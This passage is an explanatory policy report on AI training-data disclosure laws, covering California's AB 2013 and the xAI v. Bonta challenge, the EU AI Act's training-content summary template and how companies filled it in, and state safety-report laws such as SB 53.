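The definition of a developer reprinted in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) covers people, companies and government agencies, including those that substantially modify someone else's system for public use. A two-person start-up that retrains a free model and sells it as a legal assistant is therefore covered, as OpenAI is, but it has to describe only the data it used itself. The law exempts systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

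The documentation must include "a high-level summary of the datasets" that addresses twelve topics, from the sources of the data to the use of synthetic data. The law does not define "high-level", as the law firm Crowell & Moring warned clients in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). Another firm, ECJ, said some developers may claim they can summarise all their datasets together, listing a few sources without showing who supplied what. ECJ considers this arguably contrary to the law's purpose and text.

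### How the bill grew vaguer

Jacqui Irwin, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, is a former engineer. According to KQED's *The Legislature's Top Expert on Tech is Taking on the Industry* (2024), she became interested after hearing a doctors' group discuss AI for dispensing medication. She worried that such a system might be like a drug trial that tested only white suburban men.

Irwin's original bill, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), required "a description of each dataset" covering a few points, such as who owned it and when the developer had used it. By April 2024 she had added copyright, personal information, the number of data points and other topics. After that, the list stayed about the same length, but the bill required less detailed answers. The table draws on the committee analyses and on CalMatters' *AB 2013* (2024), which marks the changes between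 versions.

| Subject | Earlier wording | Wording in the law | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The datasets | A description of each dataset | A high-level summary of the datasets | May 2024 |
| Amount | The number of data points | The number, which may be in general ranges | June 2024 |
| Content | A clear definition of each category, with the format and sample values | A description of the types of data points | August 2024 |
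| Cleaning | A description of any cleaning | Whether there was any cleaning, and its purpose | August 2024 |
| Dates of use | First and last use | First use | By August 2024 |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the first to examine the bill, proposed the "high-level summary." In its analysis, *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), the committee reasoned that each answer might be harmless alone, but together they might let competitors infer a company's exact mix of data. An industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had complained that the bill did not protect trade secrets. In *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan) Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a letter opposing a later bill, the Chamber and other trade groups described the committee's amendments as "agreed upon" and intended to resolve such concerns.

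Irwin, the bill's author, made the June amendments. Shen and colleagues' *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* attributes the general ranges to lobbyists, who had argued that revealing training data could hinder competition. It is less clear who wanted the August cuts. The industry groups had asked for clearer terms and narrower definitions, but the objections quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) don't mention sample values or cleaning.

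The August version also dropped a clause that would have been useful to auditors. The June version would have let developers of systems released before 2025 rely on information reasonably available to them. A developer who couldn't find the information would have had to post a description of its search. Readers could then have distinguished a company that didn't know the answer from one that preferred not to give it.

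Lawmakers also narrowed the bill's scope. The coalition wanted it to cover only "high-risk" systems, but the August amendments limited it to generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. The law therefore covers a chatbot that writes poems but not a program that only ranks job applicants. The California Labor Federation had supported the bill partly because employers use AI to decide whom to hire. A system that only recommends a dose of medicine, close to Irwin's example, would also fall outside the law.

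Opposition among lawmakers disappeared as the bill changed. BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 2013* (2024) records an Assembly vote of 56 to 8 in May and a final Assembly vote of 75 to 0 in August.

Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that supported the bill, had told the Assembly committee that the bill would probably need to prescribe a format if ordinary readers were to benefit. It feared that companies would publish documents so technical that only a trained engineer could use them. The Legislature prescribed no format, and the largest companies published documents with too little technical detail.

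### The twelve topics and the companies' answers

The table rates the California statements of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic under a rule that another auditor could apply:

- An answer is **specific** if it gives a plain yes or no where the law asks "whether", and otherwise if it gives a named source, a year, or an amount within a factor of ten.
- An answer is **general** if the company addresses the topic without meeting that minimum.
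- A topic is **not answered** if the company is silent or refers readers to a document that doesn't contain the answer.

The ratings are based on OpenAI's wording and on what Johnston, Goodwin, and Shen and colleagues quote or report from the statements. A dash means this evidence isn't enough to decide the rating.

| Topic | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners | General | – | General |
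| 2. How the data serves the system's purpose | – | – | – |
| 3. Number of data points | General | – | General |
| 4. Types of data points | – | – | – |
| 5. Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent | General | General | General |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | General | General | – |
| 7. Whether it includes personal information | General | General | – |
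| 8. Whether it includes aggregate consumer information | – | General | General |
| 9. Whether the developer cleaned or modified it, and why | Specific | – | Specific |
| 10. Collection period | Specific | – | Not answered |
| 11. Dates of first use | Specific | – | Not answered |
| 12. Whether the developer used synthetic data | Specific | – | – |

xAI has no column because Shen and colleagues describe its lawsuit against the law and not a statement of its own. That doesn't establish that xAI published nothing.

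Only 5 of the 20 rated answers are specific. The true proportion may be higher, since critics tend to quote the weakest passages. The ratings also barely reflect that Anthropic wrote the most detailed statement. The ratings for OpenAI's dates are generous, because the company gave a single year for all its datasets and products.

On data cleaning, OpenAI says it took steps to reduce personal information. This confirms that the company processed the data and gives a purpose, which is roughly what the law now requires. Under the April wording, OpenAI would have had to describe the steps.

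On copyright, the fifth topic, the law requires a company to disclose whether its datasets include protected material or are entirely in the public domain. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee, called this a "yes or no" disclosure at a 2025 hearing transcribed by CalMatters. All three companies answered "may". The trade groups gave a clearer answer than any of the companies in their letter against Bauer-Kahan's AB 412, which would have made developers document copyrighted works and their owners. They wrote that "essentially all training data" is subject to copyright protection.

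### What twelve good answers would leave out

Even a company that addressed every topic precisely could leave readers without the information the law was meant to provide. Shen and colleagues call this the specification gap, the difference between the goals of a transparency law and the disclosures needed to achieve them. They identified the minimum information needed to achieve each goal.

A person who wants to avoid products trained on personal data needs only a short answer about whether the data includes any, and the seventh topic covers that. A novelist who wants to know whether a company used her book needs a way to ask about that book, which AB 2013 doesn't give her. An auditor who wants to check whether the data represents the people a system will serve needs a large random sample or the whole dataset. Irwin's worry about a drug trial on white suburban men is of this last kind, so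 the disclosures her law requires wouldn't settle it even if the law covered the system.

The law can still give people a starting point. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) uses the example of an illustrator who suspects that a model was trained on her drawings. A summary may give her a dataset and a collection period to check, although the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. She would learn more if the company named its datasets, but the law doesn't define "high-level", which makes it easy for companies to avoid naming them.

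### A law without its own penalty

AB 2013 doesn't assign enforcement to an agency or set a fine. The Assembly committee expected enforcement through California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful business practices. Under that law, the state's Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation, according to Shen and colleagues. If a court counted one violation per product, a company with 20 undocumented products would owe at most $50,000, though a court might count differently.

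Private lawsuits are a weak substitute. A novelist would have to show that she lost money because the company failed to disclose something, which is much harder than showing that it used her book. Even then, she could obtain only a court order or the return of her money, not a penalty.

Disclosure can be far more expensive if it leads to a copyright lawsuit. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may rationally choose not to comply. In the economists' model of costly disclosure, the law slightly lowers the value of silence but does not change the cost of disclosing. A vague summary looks even better than silence because it lets the company claim to have complied.

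When xAI sued over AB 2013, California's Attorney General did not promise to refrain from enforcing it, so enforcement remains possible. Auditors should check his office's announcements for cases before treating the law as unenforced.

### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It made three constitutional arguments. Under the First Amendment, it claimed that the state was compelling it to speak. Under the Fifth, it claimed that the state was taking its trade secrets, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime that hands competitors a roadmap". And under the Fourteenth, as *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, explains, it claimed that the law is too vague because it doesn't define terms such as "high-level", "datasets" and "data point". The first of those terms had entered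 the bill to protect companies' trade secrets.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement of AB 2013 against the company during the case. AI Law Wiki's *xAI v. Bonta* summarises his reasons. xAI had described its trade secrets only in general terms and had not proved that it had unique datasets or methods that disclosure would destroy. If the state did take its property, xAI could sue for compensation later. On free speech, he applied the test for commercial speech, which requires a state to show that its law directly advances a substantial interest without going further than necessary, and found that AB 2013 would probably pass. He also found xAI unlikely to succeed on its other constitutional claims, but he did not issue a final judgment.

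xAI appealed, and much of the dispute is now about whether a training-data summary is commercial speech. California argues that it is, because it gives people facts that help them choose between products. In a brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), Bonta called this "classic commercial speech". xAI replies that the state hasn't shown how the information would help consumers, and that the real beneficiaries are its competitors. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which often defends speakers against the government, took California's side. In the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that large developers control information the public needs and that transparency laws can break that control.

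xAI's arguments about secrecy and vagueness pull against each other. If a company may answer in broad terms, it need not reveal any secrets. The two fit together only if a company can't safely guess how broad is too broad, which is a reasonable complaint about an undefined phrase. Commentators at the Institute for Law & AI, cited on Kris Yotam's wiki, think xAI's trade-secret argument is weaker because OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries without apparently giving away anything sensitive. That assumes their summaries satisfy the law.

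California's defence has a similar weakness. The state needs the summaries to be informative enough to help consumers but general enough to protect trade secrets. The more readily it accepts answers like those in the table, the harder it is to argue that consumers learn anything from them.

The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026 and, according to Popular AI, had not published a decision by 28 November. Its ruling will decide only whether to block enforcement while the lawsuit continues.

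### How much of the information was new

The law clearly prompted OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to publish their California statements. But all three had already described their training data in some form, so it is fair to judge the law by what the statements added.

OpenAI's statement added to its earlier description of GPT-5's data by mentioning synthetic data, a total in the trillions of tokens and two approximate dates. Readers could already have guessed the scale from Meta's figure for Llama 3. Google acknowledged using aggregate consumer information, personal information or both. Anthropic's "billions of tokens" probably left readers worse informed, because it suggested a total far smaller than was plausible.

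Copyright holders gained little from OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements, because neither company named a dataset. Neither statement would earn the point that the 2025 transparency index gives for naming the five largest sources.

These companies may be a poor guide to the law's overall effect because they were already publishing long documents and had lawyers ready to write cautious ones. A small developer that had never described its data might have to disclose much more to comply. Counting the small developers that described their data before and after January 2026 would give better evidence, although the European Union's disclosure duties, which began in August 2025, would have led some of them to publish anyway.

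## The European Union's standard form for training data

Unlike California's law, the European Union's disclosure rules include a standard form. They apply to every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, meaning a model that can do many kinds of task, like those behind chatbots. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires these companies to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

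The Commission published the template on 24 July 2025, and the duty to publish a summary of training data began on 2 August. A company must publish its summary by the day it releases a model in Europe, but it has until August 2027 for models released before the duty began. The AI Office could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026. For a year, companies had a template and a legal duty but no immediate risk of a fine, which helps to separate the effect of the template from the effect of enforcement.

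### What a company has to enter

The Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary, but according to an explanatory passage in it, the summary should be "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed" and should take account of trade secrets. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) therefore requires companies to give the most detail about datasets that anyone can download and the least about data they license. Companies don't have to give the proportions of their training mix or list individual works.

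| Field | What the company must enter | Specific answer required? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact names and the date of release in Europe | Yes |
| Amount of data | One of three ranges each for text, images, audio and video | Only a range |
| Newest data | Month and year | Yes |
| Free public datasets | Names and links for "large" ones, a description of the rest | For large ones |
| Data licensed by rights holders | Yes or no, and the kind of data | Only yes or no |
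| Private datasets from anyone else | Names if the public already knows them, otherwise a description | Rarely |
| Web crawling | The crawler's name, purpose and behaviour, the start and end months, and the kinds of website | For the name and months |
| Crawled websites | The top 10 per cent of domain names by amount of content | Yes |
| User data | Yes or no for the model itself and for other products, and a description of those products | Only yes or no |
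| Synthetic data | Names of models on the market that generated it, a description of any others | For models on the market |
| Other sources | A description | No |
| Opt-outs and illegal content | A description of the company's measures | No |

The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so its width is

10¹³ / 10⁹ = 10,000

A company that ticks the middle range for text might have used the equivalent of anywhere from 7,500 to 75 million books, assuming three-quarters of a word per token and 100,000 words per book. The middle range spans a factor of 1,000 for images and 100 for audio and video. All three ranges are too wide to meet the minimum standard used to rate the California statements, which required an amount within a factor of ten.

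The top range has no upper limit. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard compared the summaries he could find in July 2026 and found SmolLM3, a free model small enough to run on a laptop, in the same text range as GPT-5.5. In a later comparison of 11 summaries, he found six in the top range, five in the middle and none in the lowest, so the ranges separated the models into only two groups. A developer can add its own figure, as the Swiss AI Initiative (2026) did by entering "17 trillion tokens" for its free model Apertus 1.5.

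Companies must name a public dataset only if it is "large", meaning that it makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data of one kind, such as text. Books3, for example, has 196,640 books, or about 26 billion tokens at 100,000 words each. A company whose public text datasets totalled more than about 870 billion tokens wouldn't have to name it, and the Allen Institute's Dolma alone has about three trillion.

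### The list of crawled websites

The most useful field for publishers is probably the list of websites that a company's crawler copied. A newspaper that found its address there could ask whether the company had respected its opt-out.

The instruction became less clear as the Commission revised it. An early version, as summarised by the law firm Slaughter and May, required the top 10 per cent of domain names for each kind of data. The final version requires the top 10 per cent "in a representative manner across all modalities where applicable". In August 2025, *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported uncertainty about whether companies should rank each kind of data separately or all kinds together, and about how to measure size. If a company ranked all websites together by file size, a site with a few hours of video could outrank a newspaper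 with decades of articles.

Small companies can list the top 5 per cent of domains or the top 1,000, whichever is fewer. The Commission also recommends but does not require that companies tell rights holders, on request, whether they took content from a website that isn't on the list. Open Future (2024) had proposed a weighted list of the top 5 per cent of domains or the top 100,000, which would have given readers some idea of how much data came from each.

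### A grading scheme with 242 questions

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, turned the form into a checklist of 242 questions, which they call metrics. Seven of the checklist's eight sections cover parts of the form, and the eighth covers the document as a whole, including whether readers can find it.

Each question also belongs to one of six dimensions. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score. Accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness score, which is meant to reflect whether someone could act on the information. A scorer gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 and multiplies it by a weight for its importance. The scores exclude questions that don't apply, so a company without a crawler isn't penalised for leaving the crawler's name blank. The scores do include optional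 fields, to reward companies for filling them in.

The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) applies the scheme to OpenAI's summary for that model.

| Section | Questions | Transparency (%) | Usefulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The document itself | 30 | 87 | 66 |
| General information | 54 | 67 | 91 |
| Public datasets | 26 | 50 | 8 |
| Private datasets | 27 | 35 | 100 |
| Crawled data | 46 | 73 | 24 |
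| User data | 14 | 74 | 50 |
| Synthetic and other data | 28 | 93 | 71 |
| Data processing | 17 | 90 | 57 |
| Overall | 242 | 68 (C+) | 48 (D+) |

OpenAI scored 73 per cent for transparency on crawled data, although it didn't list the websites, because it answered many of the smaller questions in that section. Its disclosure about private datasets got full marks for usefulness, although it named none of them. Only the comprehension questions counted there, so a disclosure could score well by being easy to understand even if it contained almost no information.

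The overall scores are also hard to reproduce. Blankvoort and colleagues describe them as averages of the section scores, but the unweighted averages of the columns above are 71 and 58. The scorers probably apply the importance weights again when they combine the sections.

One researcher scored each summary and another checked the scores, and they recorded no disagreements. Agreement between two people who scored separately would be stronger evidence of reliability. An answer can also score high for correctness without being true. The AI Accountability Lab argues that a low-quality summary probably doesn't meet the legal duty, but that is for the AI Office and the courts to decide.

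### From five summaries to eighty

By 12 January 2026 (20 January in another passage of their paper), Blankvoort and colleagues had found five training data summaries. They had first looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none, although the duty to publish them had applied for five months. Open Future pointed out that OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty began, with only a short passage on its data.

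| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ | A |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, an open Polish project | B+ | C+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Only Microsoft's document failed. Microsoft answered the question about public datasets by saying that it follows the law on personal information, and it left out the section on user data. But Blankvoort and colleagues weren't sure that the document was meant to be the one the law requires, because Microsoft had titled it "Data Summary" and hadn't said that it was.

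In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), the same researchers argued that if small teams could fill in the form, wealthy companies could too. The argument is persuasive for most fields but not for the list of crawled websites. Apertus, Bria and SmolLM3 got full marks for crawled data because their developers reported no crawling of their own. Bielik's developers did have crawling to describe, and their summary scored only 51 per cent for usefulness on that section.

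The number of summaries rose quickly as enforcement approached. In July, Maynard's collection covered 11 models from seven providers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. He attributed the absence of Anthropic, Mistral and xAI mostly to the extra time allowed for older models, but that can't explain why Anthropic hadn't filed for Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model. By 7 August, five days after enforcement began, AIAL had found 39 summaries and thought 20 more models needed one. All six leading developers had filed at least one.

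On 2 December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models without one. The number of summaries had doubled in four months, but the share of models with one had barely changed, from 66 per cent (39 of 59) to 63 per cent (80 of 126). Both shares are rough. Twelve of the 16 ungraded summaries are Microsoft's, mostly for older models such as Phi-1 that didn't need one until 2027.

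The list of missing summaries is preliminary too. Some models on it may share a summary with another model, and others may have summaries that nobody has found. It is also incomplete, since Alibaba and Moonshot, two large Chinese developers, appear on neither list.

Google has the most missing summaries, with 14. Anthropic is missing six, IBM four and Writer two. The lab found no summary from IBM or Writer, the two highest-scoring companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, so a company that does well on a voluntary checklist may still not have filed a form that the law requires.

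The 13 summaries graded B+ or better for transparency come from smaller companies, open research projects and a Polish ministry. OpenAI's six graded summaries each got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's eight and Meta's three also got D+ for usefulness, while Google's two and Mistral's five got C.

### Which fields stayed empty or vague

In its August review, AIAL found that most companies didn't say which version of Common Crawl they had used. Mistral didn't name its crawler, so website owners couldn't block it. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter out illegal content, and Anthropic wrote that "some data was collected up to" a certain date. In its summary for Grok, xAI didn't mention removing images of child sexual abuse, although the form has a field on removing illegal content.

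AIAL also reported that "no provider has indicated which specific websites they crawl". OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, for example, list categories such as "legal and government resources" and "community and general-interest sites" in the field for domain names. AIAL found no domain names in Anthropic's summary either, despite Reddit's lawsuit against the company.

But AIAL's sentence is too broad. Apertus, Bria and SmolLM3 reported no crawling, so they had no websites to list. The finding applies only to companies with a crawler, none of which had filled in the list. It also dates from August, and the lab's December page doesn't repeat it, so one of the 41 summaries found since then may include a list.

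The summaries were hard to find. OpenAI links to its own from a general help page, *EU AI Act*, which also has advice for customers. AIAL complained that this page was separate from OpenAI's documents on each model. Blankvoort and colleagues had recommended a central website for all the summaries.

### One model in three documents

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a good comparison because the company has described its training data in three places. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the data in one sentence, which says that OpenAI used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. OpenAI's statement for California covers all the company's systems there. OpenAI's summary on the European form is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model's release.

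| Question | System card | California statement | European form |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much data? | No answer | Trillions of tokens of all kinds together | More than 10 trillion text tokens, more than 1 billion images, and more than 1 million hours each of audio and video |
| Which public datasets? | No answer | No names | Common Crawl |
| Which crawler? | No answer | No answer | GPTBot |
| When did OpenAI collect the data? | No answer | From about 2018 until now | By crawler, from about March 2013 to May 2026 |
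| Which websites? | No answer | No answer | Categories only |
| Data from other companies? | No answer | Yes, through partners | Yes, including private datasets not licensed by the rights holders |
| Data from users? | No answer | Yes | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex |
| Synthetic data? | No answer | Yes | Yes, from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed other models |
| Copyrighted work? | No answer | "May be" | The form has no yes-or-no question |
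| When did OpenAI first use the data? | No answer | 2021 | The form has no question |

OpenAI's answer about private datasets may be the most valuable, because its California statement doesn't make clear whether its partners owned the rights. The European form has separate questions for data licensed by rights holders and private data from other sources. OpenAI avoided the first question by adding a box marked "Other", but answered yes to the second. At least some of its private data therefore came without what the form defines as a commercial licence from the rights holders.

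Only the form included the names of the models that generated synthetic data, the name of the crawler, the month the crawler stopped, and the amounts of images, audio and video. It also prompted OpenAI to disclose that it had worked with "experienced professionals" to create examples of office work. Some of this was already public. OpenAI had a web page about GPTBot, and in 2020 it had named Common Crawl as a source for GPT-3.

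The California statement ends by referring readers to the system cards, but the GPT-6 Astra card contains only the one sentence about training data. The GPT-5 card listed three broad categories of data. OpenAI now gives more detail in its European summary than in the system card, which is the document most readers are likely to open.

Several answers on the form still fail the test of compatible situations:

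- OpenAI answered "No" to whether it had trained GPT-6 Astra on users' interactions with "the AI model", and "Yes" for its other products. The "No" may only mean that nobody outside the company could use Astra before its release. A reader who stopped there would wrongly conclude that OpenAI doesn't train on people's conversations.
- For the newest data, OpenAI wrote that it had collected "some data" no later than 6 August 2026. That would still be true if it had collected other data later in August.
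- The crawling field excludes collections that other organisations made, such as Common Crawl, so the start date of March 2013, before OpenAI existed, probably belongs elsewhere on the form.
- OpenAI writes that the summary covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The Commission allows one summary for several models, but only if the company clearly specifies them.

Readers can also use arithmetic to find gaps. OpenAI ticked text, images, video and audio as kinds of public dataset it had used, but the only large dataset it listed was text from Common Crawl. If no public image dataset made up more than 3 per cent of the total, there must have been at least 34 of them, because 33 could make up at most 99 per cent. The same holds for audio and video. Either OpenAI used that many small collections of each kind, or it left out a name that the form requires or read the rule differently.

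Two summaries from the same company are also easy to compare. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, five weeks before the one for Astra. The two are almost word for word the same, apart from the model's name, the document and release dates, the dates of the data, and the list of models that generated synthetic data. The stated start of crawling moved from about 2018 to about March 2013 without explanation. OpenAI calls the July GPT-5.5 document "v1", but the AI Accountability Lab had graded a copy dated 26 June, so readers can't tell what changed between the two versions.

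### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now ask companies for information, order them to correct a summary and fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, far more than a California court could plausibly impose under AB 2013.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that their title, "Simple request for information", made them sound less serious than they were. He describes the AI Office's approach before August as "very cooperative". Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered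 cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, didn't name the companies that received them.

The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may help it find false answers. It does not plan to check whether a company used particular works, so an author can't expect it to find out whether a company used her book. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The AI Accountability Lab's December page describes an investigation into the summaries but doesn't mention any fines.

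### What the form did and what enforcement did

Leading developers had filed nothing by January 2026 and had all filed something by August, most likely because enforcement was approaching. The template can't explain the change, because it has stayed the same since July 2025. OpenAI dated its summary for GPT-5.2, an older model than GPT-5.5, 30 July 2026, three days before the AI Office's powers began, and it dated its summary for Astra a day before release. Some of the growth occurred because companies released more models, and because researchers who found summaries only with great effort in August had four more months to search.

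Enforcement has not yet made OpenAI's answers noticeably more specific. The company's summary for Astra repeats most of the wording from July. But OpenAI published it only nine days after the first requests for information, too soon to have learned what the AI Office would accept, so summaries from 2027 will be a better test.

The effect of the form is harder to isolate. OpenAI gave more detail in Europe than in California, but it also faced much larger fines in Europe. Comparing fields on the same form avoids that problem, because the company, date and maximum fine are the same for every field. OpenAI ticked a range for every kind of data and named its crawler and the models that generated synthetic data. Where the form accepts a general description, OpenAI mostly gave one that could fit many companies, such as data "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts". This suggests that the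 design of a field affects the answer.

But OpenAI also gave general answers in two places where the form doesn't allow them, the yes-or-no question about licences and the list of crawled websites. Both concern copyright, where a specific answer could be expensive. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend more structured questions and a guide to what each field should contain. These would clarify ambiguous fields, such as the order of the websites or the meaning of "the AI model". They wouldn't help much with the missing list of websites, because OpenAI could hardly have misread a request for domain names like "example.com" as one for categories. Only the AI Office can deter that kind of omission, by rejecting the answer.

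## Laws that require safety reports

Every company answers the same questions on the European training-data form, but laws on safety reports let each company write its own safety rules and then penalise it for breaking them. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois won't require a published safety framework until 2028. In the EU, developers of the most capable models can show that they meet the AI Act's safety duties by following the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice.

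### What the rules require

The state laws share most of their text. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) came first. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, New York's governor reportedly threatened to veto the state's bill or replace it with California's law. A compromise put much of California's wording into the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) follows the same pattern but also requires audits.

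| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public; describes how the company "approaches" ten topics | Public; describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | As in California, from 2028 | Full text to the AI Office; a public summary where necessary to assess or reduce risk |
| Report at release | Public summaries of risk assessments, their results, outside evaluators' involvement and other steps | Same | Same, in machine-readable form | Full report to the AI Office; a public summary on the same condition |
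| Sent only to the regulator | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; serious incidents within 15 days | Same, but incidents within 72 hours | As in New York | Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or to comply with other laws | Same | Same, but an auditor sees the originals | To the AI Office, only what national security law requires; to the public, also sensitive commercial details and anything that would weaken safeguards |
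| False or misleading statements | Banned if material, unless made in good faith and reasonable | Same | Same | The AI Act penalises misleading answers to the AI Office's formal requests |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The California Legislature found that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, but it didn't write a standard form. New York's phrase "in detail" sounds stricter, but the law doesn't define how much detail is enough. New York and Illinois prescribe a form for one document, a registration statement that lists names, addresses, owners and contacts. According to MultiState, New York's regulator may add its own reporting or publication requirements.

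A company can meet the state requirements by putting the summaries in its system card, but the laws set no minimum specificity for them. For example, SB 53 requires companies to disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". SpaceXAI said that unnamed evaluators "corroborated" its findings on hacking but did not describe the extent of their work. A court might find that inadequate, but the law gives little guidance on what would be adequate.

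The EU Code is much more demanding. A company's report to the AI Office must justify why the model's risks are acceptable, including safety margins, and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Reed and colleagues found that three companies' public reports lacked similar details. Under the Code, most of this information goes only to the regulator, so the public may be no better informed than before.

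The Code is also voluntary, since a company can show that it complies with the AI Act in other ways. Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Shortly before enforcement began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had explained how its safety work fits the Code.

### Who is covered, and what they may leave out

The state laws apply in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The computing threshold gives "frontier model" a legal meaning, which it lacked when OpenAI used the phrase to explain why GPT-4.1 had no safety report. But the amount of computing used in training is among the facts that companies disclose least, so outsiders often can't tell whether a model is covered. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider this problem when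 it recommends changes to the definitions, starting by January 2027.

A company that redacts part of a published document has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the original for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing. But these rules cover only what a company wrote and then removed. Because the laws ask for summaries, a company can usually leave out a detail without redacting anything, so it may have withheld information even if its document has no redactions.

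Lawmakers also weakened the rules on misleading statements before they took effect. An analysis by the California Assembly lists amendments to SB 53 that added the good-faith exception, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made assessments of internal use confidential. New York's original bill, as summarised by the National Law Review, prohibited companies from knowingly making "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in the documents it required. The amended ban mentions only statements. A prosecutor could still argue that a half-truth is misleading, but would find it harder to act against a company that never mentioned biology.

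### How a company's own wording becomes law

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. A developer violates the law if it fails to comply with its framework or makes a misleading statement about its compliance. The state therefore enforces a standard that the company wrote. If the company promises "appropriate" safeguards, the Attorney General has to prove that the safeguards were inappropriate. He has an easier case if the company promises to stop a release when a test score passes 50 per cent, because he only has to show that it released a model that scored higher.

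The company can also change the standard, but it has to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A change can therefore take effect before the public sees it, so an auditor should note the date of the framework as well as the date of the release.

Some of the law's triggers also depend on the framework. A company has to publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" model, but it describes in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes a possible example. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". Google first replied that the existing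 evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later that it had done additional ones. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is plausible but unproven.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test of SB 53 was a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) described it as the first model the company was treating as "High" capability in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". Within days The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore SB 53.

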